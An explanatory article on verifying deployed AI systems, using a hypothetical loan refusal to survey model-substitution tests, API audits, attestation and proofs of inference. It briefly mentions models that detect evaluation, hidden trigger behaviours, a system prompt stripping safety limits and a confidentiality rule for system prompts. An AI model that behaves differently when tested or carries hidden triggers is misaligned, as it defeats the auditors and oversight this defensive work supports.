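# Verification controls for deployed AI systems: integrity audits, reasoning logs and explanation requirements

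## What there is to verify once an AI system is in use

Verification controls for deployed AI systems are methods for checking what a system is, what it did in a particular case and why. A system is deployed once an organisation uses it in real work. The people who want these checks are usually outsiders, such as customers, auditors, regulators or people harmed by the system's output. Proposals centre on three kinds of control. Integrity audits check that the system in use is the intended one, that nobody has secretly altered it and that it has no hidden behaviour. Logs record events and, with some models, the reasoning that the model wrote out before answering. Explanation requirements oblige an organisation to explain an outcome to the person it affects.

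Organisations need such controls partly because they buy so much of their AI from others. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports on *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that matter most to the firms surveyed. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same survey, adds that only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of these third-party systems, while 81% relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances. About 100 firms completed the questionnaire. They were describing themselves and had little reason to understate how well they know their own systems, so the 24% is, if anything, too high.

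### A loan refusal

Suppose a bank receives a loan application. Its software gathers the applicant's file (income, debts, repayment history), adds the bank's lending instructions and sends everything to a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, running on another company's computers. A few seconds later, the bank receives a recommendation to decline and a draft refusal letter that gives high existing debt as the reason. A clerk reads and approves both, and the bank sends the letter.

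The bank is imaginary, but PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes real banks that let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the code that runs them determine what it does with the file. Inference means running the trained model on an input to produce an output. The bank buys inference and never holds the weights. The input text is called the prompt. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the system prompt, which holds standing instructions and takes precedence, from the user prompt, which holds the current request. Here the lending policy would probably be in the system prompt and the applicant's file in the user prompt.

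Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. In the loan case, the trace might list the applicant's debts, compare them with the bank's limit and settle on a refusal. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared what the large AI companies offered in May 2026 and found that Anthropic could return the full trace to customers, whereas OpenAI returned only summaries.

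### Who can see what

Six parties contribute to the refusal or receive it. The model developer trained the weights and knows how the model performed in the developer's own tests, but knows nothing about the applicant and may not know that any bank uses the model for lending. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards agency NIST, notes that developers learn how a model is used only if the organisations deploying it pass that information back. The hosting service runs the weights on its machines and handles every prompt and answer. If it served a cheaper model than the one in the contract without telling the bank (model substitution), the bank would still receive ordinary-looking text. The software supplier built the lending software, wrote some of the model's instructions, chose which documents to attach and perhaps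 set the score below which the software recommends refusal. The bank sees the file, the recommendation, the letter and the contract, while the clerk sees only what is on the screen and the applicant sees only the letter.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues map AI supply chains in much the same way in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), but also include the firms that supply training data. They note that one company may fill several roles, so the developer and the host may be the same firm. Those at the end of the chain can often see little of what happens upstream, though a large customer can put pressure on its suppliers. A bank can negotiate for evidence when it signs the contract, but the applicant has no such opportunity because they never deal with the host.

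There may be no one who knows even the full instructions given to a model. In the arrangement Neumann and colleagues describe, the developer, the organisation using the model and the end user each add their own text and mostly see only what they added. Asking the model does not solve this, because its instructions may tell it not to disclose them. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, suggested to its customers a system prompt that tells the model to keep its rules confidential.

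Commercial secrecy explains some of the gap, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) identifies two causes that would remain even if suppliers were fully open. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when several suppliers' parts are combined. For example, the developer might have trained the model to express doubt whenever a file looks incomplete, while the supplier's software treats any expression of doubt as grounds for refusal. Each choice is defensible, but the combined system refuses everyone with a missing payslip. The bank then has to answer for a result that it cannot reconstruct. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, regard this position as common under EU law.

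An outside auditor can verify more than the bank can, depending on the auditor's access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also exposes the model's weights and internal states, the numbers it computes between input and output. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which seems too strong. This is true only if the host routes the auditor's queries to the same model as the bank's and the model behaves the same way in both settings. Rao and colleagues cite models that detected when they were being evaluated. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that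 white-box access lets auditors run stronger attacks on a model, interpret its workings and train it further, and that auditors also benefit from "outside-the-box" access to documentation, data and internal findings. The two papers are compatible, because the minimum access an auditor should have may still be too little for a rigorous audit.

### Five questions about one refusal

Suppose the applicant disputes the decision. Investigating whether the AI worked properly means answering five separate questions. The first is whether the host served the model named in the contract. The second is whether the host interfered with the run, say by cutting long files short to save money. The third is whether training left the model with a habit that appears only on a trigger, such as refusing every file that contains a certain phrase, which can happen even if the host served the right model and didn't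 interfere. The fourth is what happened on the day, including which file went in, which version answered, and whether the clerk changed anything. The fifth, which the applicant most wants answered, is why this file led to a refusal.

| Question | Control | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the named model answer? | Integrity audit: statistical test | Answers to chosen prompts, set beside answers from a known copy | The host treats test prompts like any others |
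| Did the host run it unaltered? | Integrity audit: attestation | A signed statement from hardware about which code and data it loaded and ran | Nobody has broken or faked the hardware |
| Does it hold hidden behaviour? | Integrity audit: search of the model | Suspicious outputs or internal states | The search reaches the trigger |
| What happened in this case? | Event log | An automatic record of inputs, actions, outputs, times and versions | The record is complete and nobody has rewritten it |
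| Why did the case come out this way? | Reasoning trace or explanation | Text the model wrote while working, or an account produced afterwards | The text or account reflects what actually produced the output |

Legal duties to keep logs and explain decisions apply mainly to the last two rows, so a bank could meet both duties without knowing which model it was using.

### Monitoring, verification and testing before release

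Evidence of an event is one thing and a reason to trust that evidence is another. Ansari calls the first monitoring and the second verification. Say the host's log contains a line recording that version 4.1 of the model handled the application at 14:02. That is monitoring. The bank has verification only when it has grounds to believe the line, for example because hardware that the host cannot tamper with signed it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which concerns checks on AI computing clusters, divides the verifier's job along similar lines: establish that the party under scrutiny could not have tampered with the evidence, and establish that its claims are accurate. (Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more loosely, for any measurement of a system in use.)

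Testing before release is a separate activity, which the developer carries out in controlled conditions, often before any bank has written instructions for the model. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and 87 papers, consider such tests valuable but insufficient. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, and real use involves combinations of people, data and software that no tester tried. A test result is also evidence only about the system as it was at the time of the test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that independent verifiers attach each finding to a defined service, never to a developer or brand in general, and reassess it when an updated model goes into use. Jankov and Piernot add that even an unchanged model can start to behave differently as its inputs and the surrounding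 software change.

### Claim, evidence, assumption, failure

A control uses evidence to support a claim, under certain assumptions and against a certain kind of failure. The kind of failure is easy to leave out, but the value of the evidence depends on it. For example, the host's log, if unsigned, is decent evidence for detecting accidents. If a misconfigured server sent the application to an old version of the model, the log will probably record that. The log is worth very little against a dishonest host, because the host writes it. Against an outside attacker, its value depends on whether the intruder who reached the model could also reach the log.

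Ansari applies this kind of reasoning to twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of inference. Major providers already run the technology behind fifteen of them commercially. But Ansari also rates each mechanism against adversaries of differing capability who develop the model, serve or integrate it, use it, or retrain it. By these ratings, the mechanisms are ready only where the company serving or integrating the model cooperates and hostile users have low to medium capability. None of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. This pattern seems plausible, because a company that controls the machines also controls most of the evidence about them. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement (a second rater checked seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five), so the counts deserve less weight than the pattern.

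### What a passed check leaves open

In the disputed refusal, the bank might first query the service and find that the answers match those of the named model. Even so, the host may have truncated the applicant's file, the model may contain a trigger, and the bank has learned nothing about the case or the reasons for the refusal.

*Proof of Execution* (2026), which deals with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by calling on other software), points out that a system can take a sequence of actions nobody authorised even when its attestation, the hardware's signed statement, is valid. If an auditor searches the developer's copy for hidden behaviour and finds none, that is no evidence about which copy the host loaded. A flawless log might contain the trigger phrase without anyone recognising it. An explanation that the bank works out afterwards on a reference copy of the model may describe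 that copy well, but it has no bearing on the refusal unless the same model was running that day.

Even if all five questions have satisfactory answers, the decision may still be bad. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found significant bias in language models' credit decisions. On average, minority applicants were less likely to be approved, or got worse terms. The researchers ran the models locally, so the bias came from the models themselves and not from a dishonest host tampering with them.

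The prompts given to a model can also cause harm. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models descriptions of 50 demographic groups, moving each description between the system prompt and the user prompt. In 40 scenarios about allocating resources, a description could push the models' rankings further from their baseline when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user prompt. If that carries over to lending, where a supplier puts one line could change an applicant's chances, and auditing the weights would not detect the problem.

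Testing outputs for fairness is useful, but a model can make fair-looking decisions while its internal states are biased, as *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found. The paper gave a language model mortgage applications under names associated with Black or White applicants, then compared approvals within bands of credit score, controlling for income, location, loan amount and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The internal bias may never harm anyone, but it may affect decisions when the supplier rewrites the prompt, which is a reason to repeat the test after every change.

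Sometimes the fault is in the policy the model applies rather than in the model. If the bank's policy is to refuse anyone who has moved house twice in a year, a genuine and unaltered model with nothing hidden in it will apply that policy, the log will record the refusal, and the letter will give the true reason. The applicant still has good reason to complain about the policy.

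## Statistical tests of which model is answering

The bank first wanted to know whether the host served the model named in the contract. The bank can inspect only the text it receives. A language model usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a weighted list of options, so the same loan file can produce different letters on two runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary. The bank therefore cannot tell from a single letter which model wrote it, and has to compare how often each possible answer comes back over many runs of a given prompt.

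Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, define the problem in these terms. Write P_spec(y | x) for the probability that the specified model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y | x) for the probability that the host's service does. The null hypothesis, which the auditor keeps unless the evidence goes against it, is that the host is honest:

H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x that the auditor might send

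The alternative hypothesis is that the two differ for some prompt. Auditors fix the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, and then judge a test by its power, the probability of flagging a host that has switched models. A test with 5% power and a 5% false-alarm rate is worthless because it flags honest and dishonest hosts equally often.

Under this definition, two models are the same if their output distributions are the same. A copy with different weights but exactly the same output distribution would pass, and arguably should, since the bank would never notice. But the definition is strict enough that rounding the weights or adding a default system prompt makes the null hypothesis false, because either change shifts the distribution. A failed test therefore shows that the service differs from the reference, but not whether anyone cheated.

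### Why a host would serve something else

The most obvious motive for substituting a model is to save money. A host could advertise the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), answer with the 70-billion version and keep the savings. It could also quantize the advertised model, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision, such as 8 bits per number instead of 16. The quantized copy takes less memory, often runs faster and behaves almost like the original. Cai and colleagues also describe hosts that reroute requests to a less busy variant when demand is high, possibly with no intent to deceive.

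Other changes are unintended by the provider. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Grok, the chatbot on X, ran with modified system prompts on three occasions in 2025 because of rogue employees or bad updates.

### Asking the model its name, and reading its style

The easiest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues put identity questions to four open models and their 8-bit copies, 500 times each. At best, the answers gave the model's family and developer. The models answered questions about size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A dishonest host can also defeat this test with a one-line system prompt. When the researchers used a system prompt to tell Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models usually said they were.

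A text classifier learns from labelled samples to tell which model wrote a passage. Mingjie Sun and colleagues had earlier reached about 98% accuracy between different models and about 80% between larger and smaller models of one series. Cai and colleagues tested the same kind of classifier on the harder task of telling a full-precision model from its own 8-bit copy. They used four models, two 8-bit formats, four classifiers, and 10,000 training texts from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier might therefore catch a host that swaps Llama for Mistral, but would probably not catch one that serves an 8-bit copy of the same model.

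Exam scores are also a weak test of which model is answering. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the full-precision Qwen2-72B scored 82.17% and its 8-bit copy scored 81.99%. Because the questions are public, a host could recognise them and send only those to the genuine model.

### Comparing two piles of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the named model, and collects a pile of answers from each. If one model produced both piles, two answers from different piles should resemble each other about as much as two answers from the same pile. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures any shortfall:

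MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference, y and y′ are two answers from the host, and E means the average over such pairs. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues mainly use a kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token.

Suppose the bank asks each source four times for a one-word recommendation on the same borderline file. The reference copy returns decline, decline, decline, approve, and the host returns approve, approve, approve, decline. Let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. Within each set of answers, 3 of the 6 possible pairs match, so the average k is 0.5. Across the two sets, 6 of the 16 pairs match, so the average is 0.375. MMD² is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

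To find out whether 0.25 is large, the auditor runs a permutation test, which means shuffling the eight answers, dealing them into two piles of four, recalculating the number, and repeating. If the same model wrote every answer, the labels "reference" and "host" are arbitrary, and the real value should be typical of the shuffled ones. Of the 70 ways to deal the piles, 34 give 0.25 or more, so the p-value is 34/70, or 0.49. The bank therefore has almost no evidence that the models differ, even though the two original sets of answers look like opposites. With forty answers from each source in the same proportions, fewer than one shuffle in ten thousand would give a value at least as large as the real one, and the bank could confidently reject the null hypothesis.

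In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized copies and against watermarked ones (a watermark is a statistical pattern that a host adds to text to recognise it later). The test caught all whole-model swaps except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

Cai and colleagues got much worse results from a very similar set-up. On smaller models, the test's power to detect an 8-bit copy stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, even when every answer came from the copy. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, which found the test weak only against the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, later ran the MMD test on 8-bit copies of three small models. It usually failed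 to detect them too, though they used fewer answers. A bank would be wise to plan for the lower detection rates.

### Token probabilities and ranks

Some hosts return the probability of each token along with the text. An auditor who has the weights can run the same text through a trusted copy and compare the probabilities token by token. Cai and colleagues rate this as the strongest software check, because even a small change in the weights changes the probabilities. However, the probabilities also differed between two types of graphics processor and between two software packages when the weights were identical. Exact matching of text fails for similar reasons. With all randomness switched off, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' local copies over 100 prompts.

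The host also decides whether to return probabilities. Of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, seven returned them, most of them for only a few tokens at each position. A host that recognised an audit could return the genuine model's probabilities to the auditor and serve everyone else from the substitute.

Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test needs only text from the host. For each prompt, the auditor calls the host once and a trusted copy of the model 100 times. The auditor then uses the trusted copy to score every answer by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks in the copy's lists of likely next tokens. The host's answer is assigned a position equal to the fraction of local answers it scores above, so if it scores above 37 of the 100, its position is 0.37. When the two models are the same, that position is equally likely to be anywhere between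 0 and 1, so the positions from 100 prompts should be spread evenly. The auditor checks this with the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test.

One advantage is that the auditor never has to repeat a prompt. The bank could send ordinary-looking loan files, and the host would struggle to tell the audit from normal business. The MMD test needs several answers to each prompt, which is easier to notice.

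Zhu and colleagues score each test by its average power across substitution rates from 0% to 100%. Against a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B, the rank test scored 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. Neither scored above 0.09 against 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. The rank test was far better at catching a hidden system prompt meant to remove a model's safety limits, scoring at least 0.85. The researchers did not try the rank test against a host that knows how the test works and reroutes prompts accordingly.

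| Method | What the host must return | What the auditor must have | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model's name | Text | Nothing | The system prompt can change the answer |
| Text classifier | Many texts | Labelled texts from the candidate models | Near chance on quantized copies |
| MMD with permutation test | Several answers per prompt | Answers from a trusted reference | Low power when only some answers come from a substitute |
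| Token probabilities | A probability for each token | The weights | The host can withhold them |
| Rank-based uniformity test | One answer per prompt | The weights | Misses most 8-bit copies |

### When only some requests go elsewhere

A host need not cheat on every request. Suppose it answers a share q of them with a substitute R and the rest with the named model P. The bank then samples from the mixture Q = (1 − q)P + qR. MMD² is the squared distance between the average features of two distributions, where the choice of kernel fixes what counts as a feature. Write μ for these averages. Then:

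μ_Q − μ_P = (1 − q)μ_P + qμ_R − μ_P = q(μ_R − μ_P)

Squaring both sides gives MMD²(P, Q) = q² × MMD²(P, R). At 20% substitution, MMD² is 0.2² = 4% of its value under full substitution.

Suppose the named model declines the borderline file 75% of the time and the substitute declines it 25% of the time. Under full substitution, MMD² is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Under 20% substitution, the rate of declines falls only from 75% to 65%, and MMD² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. When the signal is this faint, the noise in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so the bank would need about 25 times as many answers to see the difference equally clearly. In Cai and colleagues' tests on larger models, where the test started with reasonable power, its power fell to about 0.05 once 8-bit copies supplied only 20% of the answers.

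As substitution becomes rarer, the number of requests an auditor needs grows more slowly if the auditor looks for individual telltale answers instead of averaging over all of them. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, point out that some substitutes give answers which the named model almost never gives, so the auditor can wait for one. If the substitute handles 20% of requests and half of its answers are of this kind, one request in ten produces a telltale answer, and 30 requests give a 95% chance of at least one. At 5% substitution the auditor needs 120 requests, four times as many, whereas a test based on averages would need sixteen times as many.

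Zhang, Zhang and Qin test which model is answering by asking for random digits and strings, since each model's attempts at randomness show distinctive patterns. With 80 requests, their audit caught 30% substitution 85% of the time and raised false alarms 1.7% of the time. But this result covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that were distinct enough to test. The excluded pairs included closely related models, which a cost-cutting host would probably prefer to swap. The host may also notice if a lending system suddenly starts asking for random digits.

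### Audits of live services

Gao and colleagues ran the first of these surveys in the summer of 2024, testing 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) that served four Llama models. They flagged 11. Every Perplexity endpoint they tested failed, as did several of Amazon's, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Each test of an endpoint cost less than a dollar. Some services differed from Meta's published weights as much as an entirely different model would. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded Together AI and says that no provider saw the results before publication. The services and models have since changed, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

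Later audits exposed a problem with using exact equality as the null hypothesis. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral-7B in every trial, whereas their own test flagged it in 19%. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, and restoring it reduced the MMD figure to 21%. Zhang, Zhang and Qin then compared companies that served the same open model and could distinguish between the two companies in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attributed to quantization and differences in low-level software. If nearly all hosts differ from one another, a test of exact equality will eventually fail nearly all of them.

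Honest hosts choose their own temperature, default system prompts and repetition penalties, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore tests the weaker null hypothesis that some legitimate configuration of the named model could have produced the answers. The auditor runs each answer through a trusted copy of the model to measure how surprising it is, then adjusts for settings that affect the whole batch by finding the single temperature at which the batch looks normal on average. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising and flags the host if the count is higher than legitimate configurations tend to produce.

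*API-TAIL* tested this on 26 honest endpoints serving two open models, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, power ranged from 0.33 to 1.00, depending on the model and the request settings. Under the same allowance for honest variation, the MMD and rank tests had no power on short answers. The company adapted the rival tests itself, so the comparison may favor its own method. The new test never detected 10% substitution under ordinary user settings when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. At 25% substitution, its power was only 0.07.

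Researchers also disagree about what counts as substitution. *API-TAIL* accepts serving a model at 8-bit precision as honest, whereas Cai and colleagues treat it as a way of cheating. Statistics can't settle this, so the bank's contract has to state the precision. Otherwise, if a test fails, the bank and the host will only argue about what the host promised.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial resellers that offer GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models without documenting where they get access. They used a fingerprinting tool, which sends set questions and compares the answers with those of known models to find the closest match. Of 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. On two of the services, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In tests on known models, the tool raised false alarms 3% of the time,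 so error alone is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches.

Still, the mismatches don't all look like fraud. One service's GPT-4o-mini matched the more expensive GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini matched the more expensive GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its own fingerprint on all three services, yet its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% there, against 84% on Google's official service. A bank that checked only the fingerprint would have missed this difference. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues do not claim to know what caused it.

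### A watermark in the reasoning summary

Several companies hide the model's full reasoning trace and give customers a summary of it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes checking the model's identity from that summary alone. A trusted auditor uses a secret key to pick a list of words for each model, then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. To check a summary, the auditor counts how many of its words are on the list for the model the host claims to be using.

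At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of substituted summaries across three kinds of task. The main experiments used four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, much smaller than those a bank would probably buy. Average detection fell to 79% when the researchers translated the summaries into another language and back. For the worst pairing of models, a host that trained a substitute to imitate watermarked summaries could fool the auditor in up to 63% of cases.

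The scheme works only if the host cooperates by running the add-on, and it verifies only the summary. A host could produce the summary with the genuine model and the refusal letter with a cheaper one, and still pass the check. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a customer who needs proof about the answer itself combine the method with something like attestation.

### Serving faults

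Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping faults that degraded its service of its own Claude models in August 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On 25 August, a misconfiguration began to produce out-of-place tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer. A change made at about the same time triggered a compiler bug that could exclude the most probable next token.

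In its account, Anthropic mentions no outside statistical test that caught any of this. Users complained, but at first the company could not tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

A test based on averages would probably not have done better. By the q² rule, misrouting 0.8% of requests leaves less than a ten-thousandth of the full signal, and misrouting 16% leaves under 3%. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, whereas these tests generally assume that each answer is an independent draw. However, an auditor looking for answers that the model should almost never give might have found the stray Thai characters quickly, provided that the auditor had a record of Claude's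 normal behaviour. Outsiders do not have Claude's weights, so they could only have built that record from the service itself.

### Closed models

If the bank's host serves an open model such as Llama, an auditor can download the weights and run a trusted copy for comparison. With a closed model, only the developer and its chosen partners have the weights. A reseller's customers can still compare the reseller's service with the developer's official one, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did, if they assume the official service is genuine. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their factual knowledge, makes a similar assumption because it takes its reference fingerprints from a fixed route through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. A bank that buys directly from the developer has no independent service to compare against.

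An auditor can also compare a service with its own past behaviour, an option that Gao and colleagues included in their framework. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues made this much cheaper by using "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time. On a border input, it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, and a tiny change in the weights is enough to break the tie. The auditor sends random prompts three times each, keeps those that produced more than one answer, records the mix of answers, and sends the same prompts again later. On most commercial services, fewer than 1,500 requests were enough to find suitable prompts. The researchers tested the method on 131 endpoints and estimated that it costs a thirtieth as much as comparable methods.

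Monitoring can cost even less when the host returns token probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly requested a single token of output and averaged its probability across requests. This method could detect one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

These methods can show that a service has changed, but they can't identify the model behind it. If the host served a cheaper model from the first day of the contract, that model becomes the baseline and every later check passes. A change may also have a legitimate cause, such as a safety update or new hardware. The bank can ask the host what happened on the date of the change and, if the contract requires notice of updates, compare the answer with the notices it received.

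To draw any conclusion about the day of the disputed refusal, the bank needs a baseline from before that day and a check from soon afterwards. Even then, the result applies to the service as a whole, and this application may have been one of the few that the host sent to another model.

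## Hardware and cryptographic evidence of what was run

To find out what happened to one loan application, the bank needs evidence of that specific run from the machine that processed it.

An answer has computational integrity if the stated weights and code, unaltered, produced it. Write w for the weights, c for the code and its settings, x for the complete input and r for the random numbers used to pick tokens. The host's claim about an answer y is then:

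y = Run(c, w, x, r)

Repeating the run on a trusted machine and comparing the answers rarely proves what was originally run, because the same weights can give slightly different results on different chips and software.

Security specialists usually mean more than this by integrity. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, count an AI system as intact only if nobody has tampered with its weights, its training data or the infrastructure for training and inference. If someone corrupts the training data but the host runs the resulting weights faithfully, the answers still have computational integrity.

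### File hashes and signed weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a developer publishes the hash of its model's weights, anyone with a copy of the file can compute its hash and check whether it matches the published one.

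A hash check is far stricter than a statistical test. The 8-bit copies that many of those tests missed consist of different bytes, so their hashes differ. But harmless changes also fail the check. If a host saves the same numbers in another file format, the hash changes, and the mismatch doesn't show whether the difference matters.

Hashing a model is quick. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a machine that hashes one gigabyte a second finishes in a little over two minutes.

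The bank also has to know that the published hash came from the developer, so the developer creates a digital signature by signing the hash with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved exactly this file. The bank must still trust that the public key belongs to the developer and that nobody has stolen the private key. It must also trust that the developer understands its own model, because a developer that doesn't know its training data contained poisoned text will sign the resulting weights in good faith. Signatures on old versions stay valid, so a host could serve last year's version and still pass the signature check unless the bank also checks which version the developer signed.

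### The right file on the wrong disk

Suppose the bank sends an auditor to the host's data centre. The auditor hashes the weights on a disk, gets the developer's published value and accepts the result. Everything the host told the auditor was true, but the server that answers the bank's requests is running an 8-bit copy from another disk.

The auditor checked the file the host stores, which doesn't tell the bank what the host runs. To establish that the stored file led to the refusal letter, the auditor would need to know that the server loaded those bytes into memory, that the program there used them and no others, that it received the applicant's file as the bank sent it, and that its answer reached the bank unchanged. A dishonest host can violate any of these conditions without changing the file on the disk.

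Hashing the contents of the server's memory would give better evidence of what was run, but the host's own software would have to report the hash, and the host could write software that always reports the value the auditor expects. The check therefore requires some component on the machine that the host does not control.

### Attestation from protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated zone in a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter, even if the machine's owner instructs it to. Cai and colleagues note that NVIDIA has built this technology into its Hopper and Blackwell chips, which are powerful enough to run language models.

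In the loan case, attestation could work as follows. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software as it loads to produce a measurement. That software then hashes the weights and adds the result to the record of measurements. Before sending any loan files, the bank sends the server a random number. The protected environment creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the chip puts the public key, the bank's random number and the measurements into a report. The chip signs the report with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.

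The bank now checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the random number is its own, which rules out an old report. It also compares the measurements with published reference values. If everything matches, it encrypts the loan file with the key from the report and sends it. Only the environment that made the report can decrypt the file, so no other server can process it. Without this last step, the host could produce reports on a machine that passes the checks and do the work on another.

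A valid report proves that a genuine chip loaded software and weights with specific hashes. It doesn't prove that the software behaved properly, so someone has to read the code. Cai and colleagues conclude that attestation needs open-source software for running the model and a way to distribute or verify the hashes of the weights. Without a reference value, the bank could verify the report's signature but wouldn't know what the signed hash represented. The developer of a closed model could publish a hash while keeping the weights secret, which would let the bank check that the file was the same as last month's but not see what was in it.

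Attestation also requires the bank to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could sign false reports that a piece of software had run, and the host is well placed to try because it has physical access to the chips.

The protection seems to reduce speed only modestly. In 2025, Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on a single NVIDIA H100, with and without protection. With one request at a time, throughput fell from 117 tokens a second to 99, a loss of 15.4%. With 64 simultaneous requests, it fell from 971 to 943, or 2.9%. The researchers consider this second figure the most important to hosts, who serve many customers at once and charge by the token. The wait for the first token grew by 9.2% with one request and 16.2% with 64, but even the larger increase was only 11 milliseconds, which a clerk waiting a few seconds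 for a letter would not notice. However, these figures are for a small model on one chip. A large model runs on many chips that constantly exchange data, and the protection has to extend to the connections between them, which could slow the model more.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof would let the bank check the computation without trusting either the host or a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. The host runs the model and returns a proof along with the answer. The bank then runs a verifying program on the commitment, its input, the answer and the proof. The program accepts only if weights matching the commitment produce that answer from that input. The proof is called "zero-knowledge" because the bank learns nothing else about the weights. A host that used a different file could not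 produce a valid proof, so the trick with the two disks would fail.

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and there is an old shortcut for checking such products without redoing the multiplication. Suppose the host claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. The bank can instead pick a random column of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n². For n = 4,000, that is 48 million multiplications instead of 64 billion.

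For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the host claims that the last number is 51. The bank picks r = (1, 2). Then Br = (17, 23) and A(Br) = (63, 143), but the host's matrix gives Cr = (63, 145), so the bank can see that the claimed product is wrong. A false product passes only if the random numbers happen to cancel the error. If the bank draws each number from a billion possibilities, the chance of that is at most one in a billion.

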